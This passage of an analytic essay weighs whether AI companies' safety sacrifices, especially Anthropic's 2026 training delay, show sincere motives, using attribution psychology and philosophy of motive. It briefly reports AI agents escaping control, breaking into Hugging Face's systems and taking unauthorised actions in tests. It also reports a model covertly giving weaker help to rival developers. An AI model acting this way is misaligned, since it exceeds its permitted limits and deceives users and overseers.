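Amodei openly intended one of the benefits. He called the voluntary steps "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning the principles behind his proposed legislation, which Sacks calls regulatory capture. A company that asks lawmakers to slow everyone down is more persuasive if it has slowed down first. Amodei had also put himself under pressure to act. In September, he had declared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, so starting the next training run on schedule two months later would have looked hypocritical.

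Anthropic's staff wanted a slower pace too. In July, employees of several frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei. By November, Anthropic also faced open hostility from people it had once considered allies. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The pressure is well documented, but nobody has published evidence that the delay kept any employee from leaving.

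Anthropic needed better security in any case. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April and had blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Stolen weights would let a competitor run Anthropic's best model without paying to train it. Suppose a theft would cost the company $50 billion, and six more weeks of work reduced the probability of a theft by one percentage point. The work would be worth $500 million, enough to cover a two-week delay in release but not a six-week one. However, the benefit of waiting includes only the protection that Anthropic could not have added while training continued.

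Another possible benefit is computing capacity, because processors that would have trained the next model could serve paying customers until January. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because demand for its Astra model had strained its capacity. Altman was discussing a voluntary pause in development at about the same time. But it is only conjecture that Anthropic used its freed processors this way. Training will need them in January, so Anthropic gains only if it has more or cheaper capacity by then.

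| Possible benefit | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Support for new laws | Amodei meant the steps to demonstrate his principles | That they will win any votes |
| Staff and critics | Employees' letter, resignations, protests | That fewer people will leave |
| Security | Anthropic had been expanding this work since April | How much of it required a delay |
| Computing capacity | A shortage at OpenAI | That Anthropic sold the freed capacity |

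### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI had stopped training twice in the preceding months, both times after its AI agents escaped its control. It paused some training for two weeks in August after several models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic revealed a similar pause of several weeks after two incidents in July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

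Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI had paused training again because agents had escaped from a supposedly secure test environment the weekend before. On 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI announced that it had resumed internal use of its most advanced systems and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The second pause had therefore covered both activities and lasted about four weeks.

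OpenAI probably gave up more per week than Anthropic did, because it stopped its own staff from using its best models. But its pause is weaker evidence of a safety motive. A company whose agents have just broken out for the second time risks lawsuits, government intervention and the loss of customers' data if it carries on, so even a company that cared only about profit would probably have stopped. The same is true of Anthropic's pause in the summer. In November, however, Amodei said that no incident had forced the decision, so Anthropic was under less immediate pressure to stop.

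However, Anthropic could wait six weeks without giving OpenAI, its closest competitor, much of an advantage. The LessWrong commenter Roger Dearnaley pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. OpenAI had announced the end of its pause a month before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic's managers probably took the pause into account.

Both companies had reason to believe that caution would be rewarded. Altman said in September that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks, but that maintaining confidence in American developers made it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Nolan had already written that the two companies seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. A six-week gap between training runs,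 with every current product still on sale, suits that competition. The delay would be much harder to explain commercially if Anthropic extended it beyond January while OpenAI was training at full speed.

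## Which sacrifices still say something about motive

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026 and cited safety, but most people would infer different motives for the two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the break-in at Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause. Anthropic had no such emergency in November. Social psychologists have studied how people infer motives from actions since the 1960s, and two of their results help compare the cases.

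### Discounting and non-common effects

Harold Kelley's discounting principle holds that an observer should be less sure of one cause of an event when another plausible cause is present. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) gives the example of someone who finds the lawn wet and concludes that the new sprinklers worked. The morning paper then reports that it rained overnight. The sprinklers may still have worked, but the wet grass is no longer a good reason to think so.

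Suppose an outsider gives a company a 50% chance of caring about safety for its own sake and, independently, a 50% chance of having a commercial reason to make some sacrifice. The company makes the sacrifice if at least one of these is true. That happens in three of the four equally likely combinations, and the company cares about safety in two of those three. Seeing the sacrifice therefore raises the outsider's estimate that the company cares about safety from 50% to 67%. The estimate returns to 50% if the outsider then learns that the company had a commercial reason, and rises to 100% if the outsider learns that it had none.

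The size of the drop depends on how strong the commercial reason was. If only half of the companies that don't care about safety would make the sacrifice for that reason, seeing the sacrifice raises the estimate to 80%, and learning of the commercial reason lowers it only to 67%. The estimate should fall below the original 50% only if commercial reasons are more common among companies that don't care. A cynic who counts every private benefit against a company assumes this and needs evidence for it.

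Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed a second rule in 1965, which they called the law of non-common effects. To infer why someone chose an option, observers should look at the consequences that the rejected option lacked. If a doctor chooses between two hospitals in the same city with the same pay and hours, and picks the one that treats mostly poor patients, the patients are probably the reason. If that hospital also pays more, observers can infer much less about the doctor's motive. Jones and Davis also expected unattractive choices to be more informative, because fewer explanations come to mind. For example, a student who stays up all night to finish a paper probably has a deadline.

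People often ignore these rules. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a 1967 experiment in which students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Those told that a debate coach had assigned the writer's position still tended to think the writer believed it, though less strongly than when the writer had chosen freely. Supporters of an AI company may make the same mistake when the company does something its situation required. People can also be too suspicious. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

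### Five tests

A private benefit can explain a decision only if the people deciding expected it. If the benefit is a reward from customers or officials, they also have to find out about the act. Jones and Davis's rule adds a comparison with whatever else the company could have done. Finally, a benefit to the company explains less if the people deciding had to pay the cost themselves. These points lead to five questions, and a yes to any of them is some evidence of a motive beyond private benefit:

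1. Unforeseen benefit: was the benefit hard to foresee?
2. Hidden act: was the act hidden from those who would reward it?
3. Excess: did the act go further than the benefit required?
4. Cheaper route: did the company pass over a cheaper way to the same benefit?
5. Personal cost: did the people who decided bear the cost?

A safety sacrifice is better evidence of motive when the company did not foresee benefiting from it. Volvo's decision to make seat belts standard in 1959 meets this test, because much of the car industry then believed that safety did not sell. Its speed cap does not, because its chief executive had predicted that the cap would attract more buyers than it drove away.

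Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is the best example of a hidden sacrifice, since customers could not reward a company for withholding a product they had never heard of. But secrecy is evidence about motive only when the private benefit depends on people knowing about the sacrifice. Anthropic also at first hid from users that its Fable model gave weaker help to people building frontier models. It would have gained from slowing its rivals whether or not anyone knew, so hiding those limits was not evidence of a safety motive.

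Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example of a sacrifice larger than its private benefits required. If the founders had wanted only to reassure customers and recruits, they could have let the trustees elect one or two directors. Instead, they agreed to let them eventually elect a majority of the board. The extra seats probably added little goodwill, but they put the founders' control at risk.

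When a sacrifice brings a company several benefits, we have to ask separately whether it could have gotten each one with a smaller sacrifice. Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic could have had the publicity without restricting the model, so publicity does not explain the restriction. Closer ties with large customers might explain it, because those companies valued getting the model before everyone else.

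Managers usually make sacrifices with shareholders' money, so they rarely bear the cost themselves. Ilya Sutskever gave up pay of his own when he joined OpenAI for about a third of what Google had offered. Amodei's position is less clear. At the offer price, a 1% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost him $199 million on paper, or about $40 million if he keeps his promise to give away 80% of his wealth, and neither loss would change his life much.

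### The AI cases compared

The dollar figures in this table are rough estimates, and several depend on guesses about sales and profit margins.

| Act | Cost | Main private benefit | What the company could foresee | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's openness and non-profit form (2015) | Small at first, apart from the shares it could not offer | Researchers | The benefit, which the founders discussed by email | Personal cost, in part |
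| Holding Claude back (2022) | Unknown, possibly very large in hindsight | A better product and, later, a reputation for restraint | The better product, but not the public credit | Hidden act; unforeseen benefit, in part |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (by 2023) | Some of the founders' control | Trust of recruits, customers and officials | Most of the benefit | Excess, cheaper route and personal cost, all disputed |
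| Supporting California's SB 53 (2025) | Under 0.01% of revenue, plus political hostility | Influence over the rules | The benefit and some of the hostility | None clearly |
| Banning Chinese-owned customers (2025) | $75 million to $150 million of gross profit a year | Less copying, goodwill in Washington | Both, but not how well the ban would work | Excess, disputed |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms (2026) | At least $150 million of revenue a year, with billions at risk | Loyal staff, new subscribers | The staff's loyalty, but not the jump in downloads | Unforeseen benefit, in part; cheaper route, disputed |
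| Restricting Mythos Preview (2026) | About $185 million | Ties with large customers and officials | Nearly all of it | Cheaper route, in part |
| Limiting Fable's help to rival developers (2026) | Up to $9 million of revenue a year | Slower rivals | All of it | None |
| Delaying training (2026) | Up to $0.8 billion of gross profit, plus the transferred staff | Support for new laws, calmer staff, better security | All three, but not the share price | Excess and personal cost, both disputed |

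The Trust's entries are disputed because the founders may have expected from the start that they could overrule it. If so, they risked little, and the extra board seats were mostly for show. But for about three years, before they had special votes, they would have needed other shareholders' support to do so. An advisory panel of equally distinguished people would have been a less risky way to impress customers, but it might not have satisfied recruits who wanted real limits on the founders' power.

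Whether Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is evidence of its motive depends on which benefit it wanted. Anthropic went further than it needed to if it wanted to stay on good terms with Washington, since blocking access from inside China, as OpenAI did, was probably enough for that. But to prevent copying, it had to include subsidiaries in other countries, because they could pass on what they learned from Claude.

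In the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI's deal looks like a way to get the same public credit while giving up less. Anthropic could have tried something similar, but its employees might not have believed it, and keeping their loyalty was the benefit it could most easily foresee. Its refusal also fails the test of excess, because Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions and kept two that were popular with the public. A sincere company would also keep the limits it cared about most, so this is weak evidence either way.

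The disagreement about the training delay is over how much Anthropic needed to do to make Amodei's proposed laws credible. The 14-day wait and the transfer of more than 100 employees might have been enough, in which case the six-week delay was excessive. But Anthropic was trying to win over people who wanted far more, and for them six weeks was close to the minimum. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction "but not far enough", and his group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

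All nine acts had at least one private benefit that the company could foresee, and none passes all five tests. They differ most in how much the company put at risk. Anthropic risked billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms and almost nothing by limiting Fable's help to rivals. The Trust stands out because the founders gave away some of their own power. The Trust, the Pentagon refusal and the decision to hold Claude back in 2022 are therefore the best evidence of a safety motive. The limits on Fable's help to rivals and the support for SB 53 are the weakest.

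Anthropic can no longer make a large sacrifice in secret or be surprised by the credit it gets, as it could in 2022. So a new sacrifice can be good evidence of motive mainly if it goes further than it needs to for the company to get credit, if the company passed over an option that meant giving up less, or if the managers personally lose something.

Anthropic's strict filters against the misuse of Claude for biological weapons are a less famous measure that may still be evidence of motive. They are among nine measures from the past year that Amodei listed in October 2026 as costly and good for safety (reproduced in Mowshowitz). The filters can annoy scientists who ask harmless questions, and they mostly protect people who aren't Anthropic's customers. If they block more than lawyers and regulators would expect, they pass the test of excess. But a developer whose model helped a terrorist could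 face ruinous lawsuits, so a purely commercial company would want strong filters too. Amodei accepted that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list.

### Sacrifices by individuals

Individuals sometimes give up much more, relative to what they have, than any of these companies did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which meant he could lose equity he had already earned. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the *New York Times* put its value at about $1.7 million. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000.

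Kokotajlo did not lose his equity in the end. *Vox* published the terms in May, and OpenAI then said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said the company had never taken back vested equity. But Kokotajlo could not count on keeping his when he refused. Even if he had put the chance of losing it at only 50%, his expected loss would have been $850,000, more than 40% of what his family owned. By comparison, Anthropic's training delay cost at most about 0.05% of the company's market value.

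The law of non-common effects works well here because his two options differed in few ways. By refusing to sign, he risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, so he evidently valued that freedom more than the money. Concern about AI is the most likely reason, given why he resigned, although anger at a former employer or a general dislike of gagging clauses could have led to the same choice.

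He also gained from refusing, which made him a trusted critic of the industry. He later founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts reached a large audience. When he refused, he could have expected some respect from other people worried about AI, but hardly enough to make up for losing most of his savings. He also refused in private, before the press took an interest. If 20% of departing employees with a strong concern about safety would have done the same, and only 2% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 10. An outsider who began at even odds should then put the chance that he was sincere at 91%. The 20% and 2% are guesses, but none of the companies' acts would justify a ratio that high.

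Amodei's reported refusal of OpenAI's top job in November 2023 is much weaker evidence of motive, though Dubach rates it very highly as a signal. By refusing, he kept his stake in Anthropic and the co-founders he had chosen. Altman had said he held no equity in OpenAI, so the job might not have come with a comparable stake.

A safety motive might even have led Amodei to accept. The proposed merger could have ended the competition between two leading developers and put him in charge of both. He may have refused because he thought the merger would fail, or that Anthropic would be safer on its own. But if a sincere person and an ambitious one were about equally likely to refuse, the refusal is almost no evidence of which he was.

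His earlier departure from OpenAI is also hard to interpret. In a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and his colleagues "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". They gave up secure jobs at a well-known laboratory but gained control of a company and a large share of it, so safety was only one of several differences between staying and leaving.

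Researchers have since left Anthropic over similar worries. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and said that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) counts his resignation among a series of alarming announcements that amount to marketing for Anthropic, and says of the whole pattern, "It is the product." That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's response to Amodei. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Amodei told an interviewer that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, and that Coxon rejected this almost at once. Coxon also left two months before the company's shares began trading, and probably lost any unvested shares. He has not published how many he lost, so his sacrifice is harder to measure than Kokotajlo's.

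### What outsiders do not see

A secret sacrifice can persuade outsiders only once they learn of it. They usually hear about it from the company that made it, once the company has something to gain from telling the story, as Anthropic did with Claude. A court case or a leak is a better source, because the company does not choose which facts come out or when. Even then, managers may have acted in the hope that the story would come out. Rosenstock argues that a signal can also lose its meaning once people know how others will use it. If investors and recruits began to reward quiet sacrifices, companies would have a reason to make some and let them leak.

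A company's sacrifices may also share one commercial motive, which limits how much evidence a long list of them provides. The likelihood ratios suggested earlier were 2 for holding Claude back, 4 for the Trust, 2.4 for refusing the Pentagon and 1.8 for restricting Mythos. If the four acts were independent, an outsider could multiply these ratios to get about 35, enough to raise an estimate of sincerity from 50% to 97%.

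But suppose one commercial company in five decides early on that a reputation for caution will benefit it, and then behaves exactly as a sincere company would. A commercial company is then at least a fifth as likely as a sincere one to produce the whole list. The combined ratio cannot exceed 5, and the estimate cannot rise above 83%, even if the company adds 20 more acts of the same kind. Only an act that the imitators would refuse, such as one that sacrifices more than the reputation is worth to them, could raise the estimate further.

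Companies also choose which decisions to publicise. Amodei has admitted this about Anthropic's safety reports, as a reason for letting in outside evaluators: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He also chose what to include in his list of nine costly acts. Outsiders don't know how many serious conflicts between safety and profit Anthropic faced that year. If there were 12, it chose safety in at least three-quarters of them, but if there were 60, the nine acts account for only 15%.

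Critics can supply some of what is missing. Amodei wrote his list in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine disappointing things Anthropic had done. Several of these, such as designing its own chips and signing deals for $500 billion of computing power, are things any frontier developer would do, so they reveal little about motive. A change to Anthropic's safety policy is more informative. According to Mowshowitz, the new version abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

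Anthropic dropped that commitment in early 2026, while it was resisting the Pentagon at great risk to its business. A sincere company might have dropped it if it thought that stopping alone would only help careless competitors, while a commercial one would have been glad to be rid of it. If 40% of sincere companies and 80% of commercial ones would have dropped it, the likelihood ratio for sincerity is 0.5, which is enough to cancel the evidence from holding Claude back in 2022.

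Sacrifices a company never made are harder still to interpret, because observers disagree about what a sincere company would do. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Anthropic has left a great deal undone. But Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small", which gives him less reason to make the sacrifices Soares wants. Their absence counts against Amodei's sincerity only to the extent that he privately thinks the danger is greater than he admits.

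## Mixed motives and whether the cynical reading can be tested

In 1785 Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because fair dealing brings in customers. Kant concluded that the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth. The philosopher David Velleman contrasts him with a second shopkeeper, who would like to shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden. Customers of both shops get the right change, so they cannot tell the men's motives apart.

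Kant avoided the problem of inferring motives by telling his readers what the shopkeeper wanted. In a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, he admits that motives are "much harder" to tell apart when people also like doing what duty requires. Motives are similarly hard to tell apart at AI companies, where many employees want to work on safety and the company often profits when they do.

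A company can also be motivated by both profit and safety. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million. If it brings in $120 million and the managers value the safety at $130 million, either motive would have been enough. If the figures are $60 million and $70 million, the company acts only because it has both motives, so neither is the "real" reason on its own. When either motive would have been enough, an observer can learn more only by watching what the company does when one of them is missing.

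### A theory that fits every act

In its strong form, the cynical reading explains everything an AI company does by some private benefit. On this reading, a company that releases a model wants revenue, and one that holds a model back wants publicity, as critics said of GPT-2 and Mythos. A company that announces a delay is trying to win favor with regulators, and one that delays quietly didn't have its product ready.

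The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, describes meeting the same kind of theory in Vienna in 1919. He told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that, with this case, Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

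Popper then imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both men's actions by feelings of inferiority. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a particular amount, and astronomers could have found during an eclipse that it did not. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that a theory compatible with everything gains no support when events agree with it.

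A cynic who could explain equally well why a company held back a model or released it cannot count both outcomes as confirmation. Suppose that, if the sincere reading is right, the company has an 80% chance of holding the model back and a 20% chance of releasing it. The cynic has in effect given each outcome a 50% chance. If the company holds the model back, the evidence favours the sincere reading by 1.6 to 1, and if it releases the model, the evidence favours the cynical reading by 2.5 to 1.

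Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Psychological egoism is the theory that everyone's ultimate motive is always their own interest. The Anglican bishop Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), replied that this is true only if "self-love" covers every desire a person has, because the desire is that person's own. We would then need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates an advantage from someone who, out of friendship or revenge, "runs upon certain ruin". Likewise, every decision a company makes serves one of its goals, but that goal need not be profit.

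Butler also pointed out that revenge and ambition can go against a person's interest just as much as kindness can. An act that loses a company money may therefore have a motive other than safety. Researchers who long to build a superintelligent machine might accept lower profits to build it sooner, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers was probably motivated more by politics than by fear of runaway AI.

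Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, adds an example from William James. An ocean liner burns coal on every crossing, but that is not the purpose of the voyage. Similarly, a company can benefit privately from every safety measure it takes without taking any of them for that reason.

Feinberg also retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who reportedly stopped a coach to rescue some drowning piglets and then insisted that he had acted selfishly, for his own peace of mind. Feinberg answers that saving the piglets could give Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared about them. Likewise, Anthropic's most predictable benefit from refusing the Pentagon's terms was the loyalty of staff who might otherwise have resigned, and it gained this only because they cared about the limits.

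But Feinberg's answer does not apply to the managers. May (2011) notes in *Psychological Egoism* that a person might always want one thing only as a means to another. A man who enjoys eating must have wanted food, but he may have wanted it only for the enjoyment. Managers may likewise value their employees' concern for safety only because it keeps those employees from leaving.

May also defends egoism against the charge that nobody could refute it. An ultimate desire for something other than one's own benefit would prove egoism wrong, even if such a desire is hard to detect. And a theory that nobody can test might still be true. The strong cynic could therefore be right about AI companies, but cannot cite their conduct as proof.

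### A cynical claim that could turn out wrong

The weak form of the cynical reading holds that a company restrains itself only while doing so is profitable. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) argues for this from the timing of events, without making claims about anyone's intentions. In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. The promise was still in force in September 2025, when the company was worth $183 billion. Anthropic removed it in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. The post concludes that a fast-growing company will drop any commitment that becomes a disadvantage, however sincere the people behind it are.

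Unlike the strong form, this claim can be tested, because a company that kept an expensive promise would refute it. Anthropic arguably kept one in the same month, when it held to its two limits on military use despite a threat to billions of dollars in revenue. It could hardly have counted on gaining subscribers by refusing, although a cynic can answer that it did gain them.

If the cynic then cites influence or recruits that may arrive years later, the weak form turns into the strong one. Popper observed that admirers of a failed theory can always save it by adding an assumption afterwards, but that doing so makes it less scientific. A cynic who wants to avoid this has to say beforehand which benefits count, how soon they must arrive and how large a loss would refute the claim. The cynic also has to put a figure on "afford", since a company as rich as Anthropic can absorb almost any short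 delay. For example, a cynic might predict that no AI developer will give up more than 5% of a year's gross profit for safety unless it gets the money back within two years, which a single clear exception would refute.

The dates in the blog have another explanation. Anthropic's models became more capable over the same years in which its valuation rose, so a promise to pause that was unlikely to matter in 2023 could have cost tens of billions of dollars by 2026. A company that cares about safety only up to a point would also have dropped it, because by the rule used earlier, sincere and purely commercial companies both abandon a promise that becomes expensive enough. The two behave differently only when the sacrifice is of middling size, so only sacrifices of that size can help tell them apart.

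### Elaine and the electric shocks

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people who help strangers. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so a helper may want to relieve the sufferer or only to end their own discomfort. In 1981 Daniel Batson and four colleagues separated these motives by giving some people an easy way to leave.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes their first experiment. Each of 44 students watched what she believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while performing a task. The video was a recording of an actor. After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the assistant suggested that the student watching might take her place.

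The experimenters varied two things. They told some students that they could go home if they refused, and told the others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For some students its answers closely matched their own values and interests, which tends to increase empathy, and for the others it differed sharply. These are the percentages who agreed to take the shocks:

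| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most students with little empathy helped only when refusing meant they had to keep watching Elaine suffer. Those with more empathy helped even when they could leave, as one would expect if they wanted to end her suffering and not just their own. But each group had only 11 students, so 18% is two people.

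In a second experiment, Batson's team gave 48 students a dummy pill, telling some that it would make them uneasy and others that it would make them feel warm and sensitive. The students could then attribute that feeling to the pill and take the other as their real reaction to Elaine. Of those who thought they mainly felt distress, 75% helped when they had to keep watching, but only 33% did when they could leave. Of those who thought they mainly felt sympathy, 58% helped when they had to keep watching and 83% when they could leave.

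Defenders of egoism replied that leaving the room may not end the discomfort. A student who felt close to Elaine might expect to keep thinking about her, and might help only to avoid that. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues varied how easily people thought they would forget the sufferer and found that those with more empathy still helped when they expected to forget.

Another reply was that people help because they fear what others will think. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could volunteer to spend time with her. The experimenters used sealed envelopes to assure some students that nobody would learn of a refusal. Students asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, whether or not anyone would find out if they refused.

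The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still considers the case for altruism unproven. A religious student might believe that God knows what is in the envelope, and so still have a self-interested reason to help. Someone might also help in order to obey a rule, such as a duty to assist people in need, and that motive is neither self-interest nor concern for the person. A 2018 study of 680 people confirmed that empathy leads to helping but did not establish why.

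When Batson's team described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students with a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. They presumably felt as much concern as the earlier students, but helping would have hurt them more. A company that gives up on safety when it becomes very expensive may likewise have cared about it until then.

### Giving a company an easy way out

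To run Batson's test on a company, an outsider has to find occasions when the company could have gained the private benefit without making the sacrifice. The previous section's test of a cheaper route checks for this in one decision at a time. A pattern across many decisions would be much better evidence, as it was with the students.

Anthropic's training delay offers one way to test the cynical reading. The company has already received whatever goodwill its announcement of 30 November will bring, and it could now drop or shorten its experimental 14-day wait without much embarrassment. If the evaluators working inside Anthropic report in a year that it kept the wait for models the press ignored, the hope of good publicity would be a poor explanation.

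Those evaluators could also collect a larger sample. Suppose they found 40 decisions in which a safety measure would delay a product by a week, and the public was certain to hear about 20 of them. A company that wanted only credit might accept the delay in 15 of the 20 visible cases and 3 of the 20 hidden ones. A company that cared about safety for its own sake might accept it in 15 of the visible cases and 14 of the hidden ones. These figures are invented, and no AI company has published the records needed to calculate real ones.

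Such a study would be weaker than Batson's. He randomly assigned students to the easy or the difficult exit, whereas a company's hidden decisions may differ from its visible ones in other ways, such as how dangerous the product is. Egoists could also raise objections similar to those they raised against Batson. A chief executive who only wants to keep employees may behave well in private, because employees see decisions that the public does not. Managers may also expect a lawsuit to expose their emails one day, as Musk's did at OpenAI, just as a student may believe that God is watching.

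### What the sincere reading rules out

The sincere reading can also explain any outcome. If Anthropic slows down, it is being careful, and if it speeds up, it is keeping a careful company at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used this reasoning to defend removing the promise to pause. According to Tech Trenches, he told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argued that the change was a renewed commitment to safety. The blog accepts his logic, and he may well be right. But if keeping the promise and dropping it both count as commitment to safety, neither choice is evidence of that commitment.

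People who think Anthropic is sincere should therefore say what a sincere company would not do. AI companies usually justify racing by pointing to competition, so their behaviour is most revealing when that excuse does not apply. A law that binds every developer equally removes much of the excuse, and a company that races only because others do should want such a law to be strict. By this test, the weak bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is evidence against its sincerity and Amodei's much stricter proposals in November are evidence for it, though the company gave up little in either case.

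Competition does not excuse a company for skipping a safety measure that would not slow it down. A sincere company should be willing to give competitors a technique for preventing disasters, even if keeping it secret would win customers. It could also name in advance a level of danger at which it would stop even if its competitors did not. Anthropic's original promise did something like this, and now that the promise is gone, people who believe the company is sincere have lost one of their best tests of that belief.

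### Sincerity as a commercial asset

In June 2026 Ben Thompson proposed in Stratechery that Anthropic sincerely believes in its mission and that this belief is the source of its commercial strength. He has some sympathy with people who call the company's warnings marketing, because its safety policies so often suit its business. But he thinks its justifications for those policies work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". In his account, its researchers get to build what he calls a machine god while thinking of themselves as the people careful enough to do it. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that each resulting policy is also good for business.

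He contrasts this with OpenAI, which he describes as at war with itself after ChatGPT turned it from a research laboratory into a consumer company. OpenAI also lost many of its people to Anthropic. His closest comparison is Apple, which he says has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for its users, "and often they were".

If Thompson is right, a private benefit is a poor reason to doubt a company's sincerity, because sincerity produced the benefit. The earlier discounting example assumed that sincere and insincere companies were equally likely to have a commercial reason for a sacrifice. Suppose instead that 80% of sincere companies have one, because recruits and customers believe them, but only 40% of insincere companies do. An outsider who starts at even odds and sees the sacrifice should put the chance of sincerity at 71%. Learning that the company had a commercial reason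 lowers this to 67%, compared with 50% in the earlier example.

The evidence for Thompson's account is mixed. Google DeepMind kept its staff almost as well without a comparable story about sacrifice. The "perfect alignment" he saw between Anthropic's talent, mission and business also looked weaker by November, after several safety researchers had broken with the company. Their departure fits his view that the belief is real, since people who had joined only for the money would have had little reason to object. It also means Anthropic can lose this asset by neglecting safety.

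Thompson also made testable forecasts. He expected Anthropic to restrict direct access to its models, to sell more products tailored to particular kinds of work, and to explain both as safety measures. He also forecast that Anthropic would eventually train on customers' data. Its retreat on storing that data does not refute this forecast, because he allowed for customers' objections.

### Self-deception

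Thompson finds sincere belief more worrying than cynicism, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything. A company may report its motives honestly and still be wrong about them. Feinberg accepts that people often hide their motives from themselves behind words like "duty". He objects only to the leap from "often" to "always", which he considers a claim without enough evidence rather than a fallacy.

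An experiment published in 1995 shows how self-interest can distort an honest judgement. The economist Linda Babcock and three colleagues had pairs of students try to settle a lawsuit over a road accident. Each student first guessed privately what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had no reason to pretend. When students knew which side they would represent before they read the case, 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading it, 6% failed, and the two sides' guesses were much closer together.

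AI companies also make some judgements before they know how much revenue is at stake. Anthropic promised in 2023, when it had little revenue to lose, to pause if necessary. By 2026 it had a great deal to lose, and it decided that pausing while its competitors continued was unwise. Self-interest was less likely to bias the earlier judgement. But Anthropic knew much more by 2026 about how fast its competitors would move, so the later judgement may still have been better.

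Outsiders can also check whether a company's close safety decisions consistently favour its business. Suppose a company faced ten such decisions, and in each one safety was equally likely to favour or oppose the option that suited the business. An unbiased judge would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of siding with the business all ten times. Anthropic's record is not that one-sided, since it includes the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but outsiders don't know how many close decisions there were. A better check would be to have evaluators with no stake in the company judge the same questions from the same evidence before they learn what it decided.

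### When good conduct pays

Some people would say that a company's motives don't matter if it behaves well. Kant's shopkeeper will keep giving correct change as long as it brings in customers. A company that loses money by being careful may go broke, or its shareholders may replace its managers. If care is profitable, it can outlast the founders and spread to competitors that don't value it for its own sake. Butler saw no special conflict between private and public good. He wrote that sunlight and air are no less to our own advantage because other people enjoy them too.

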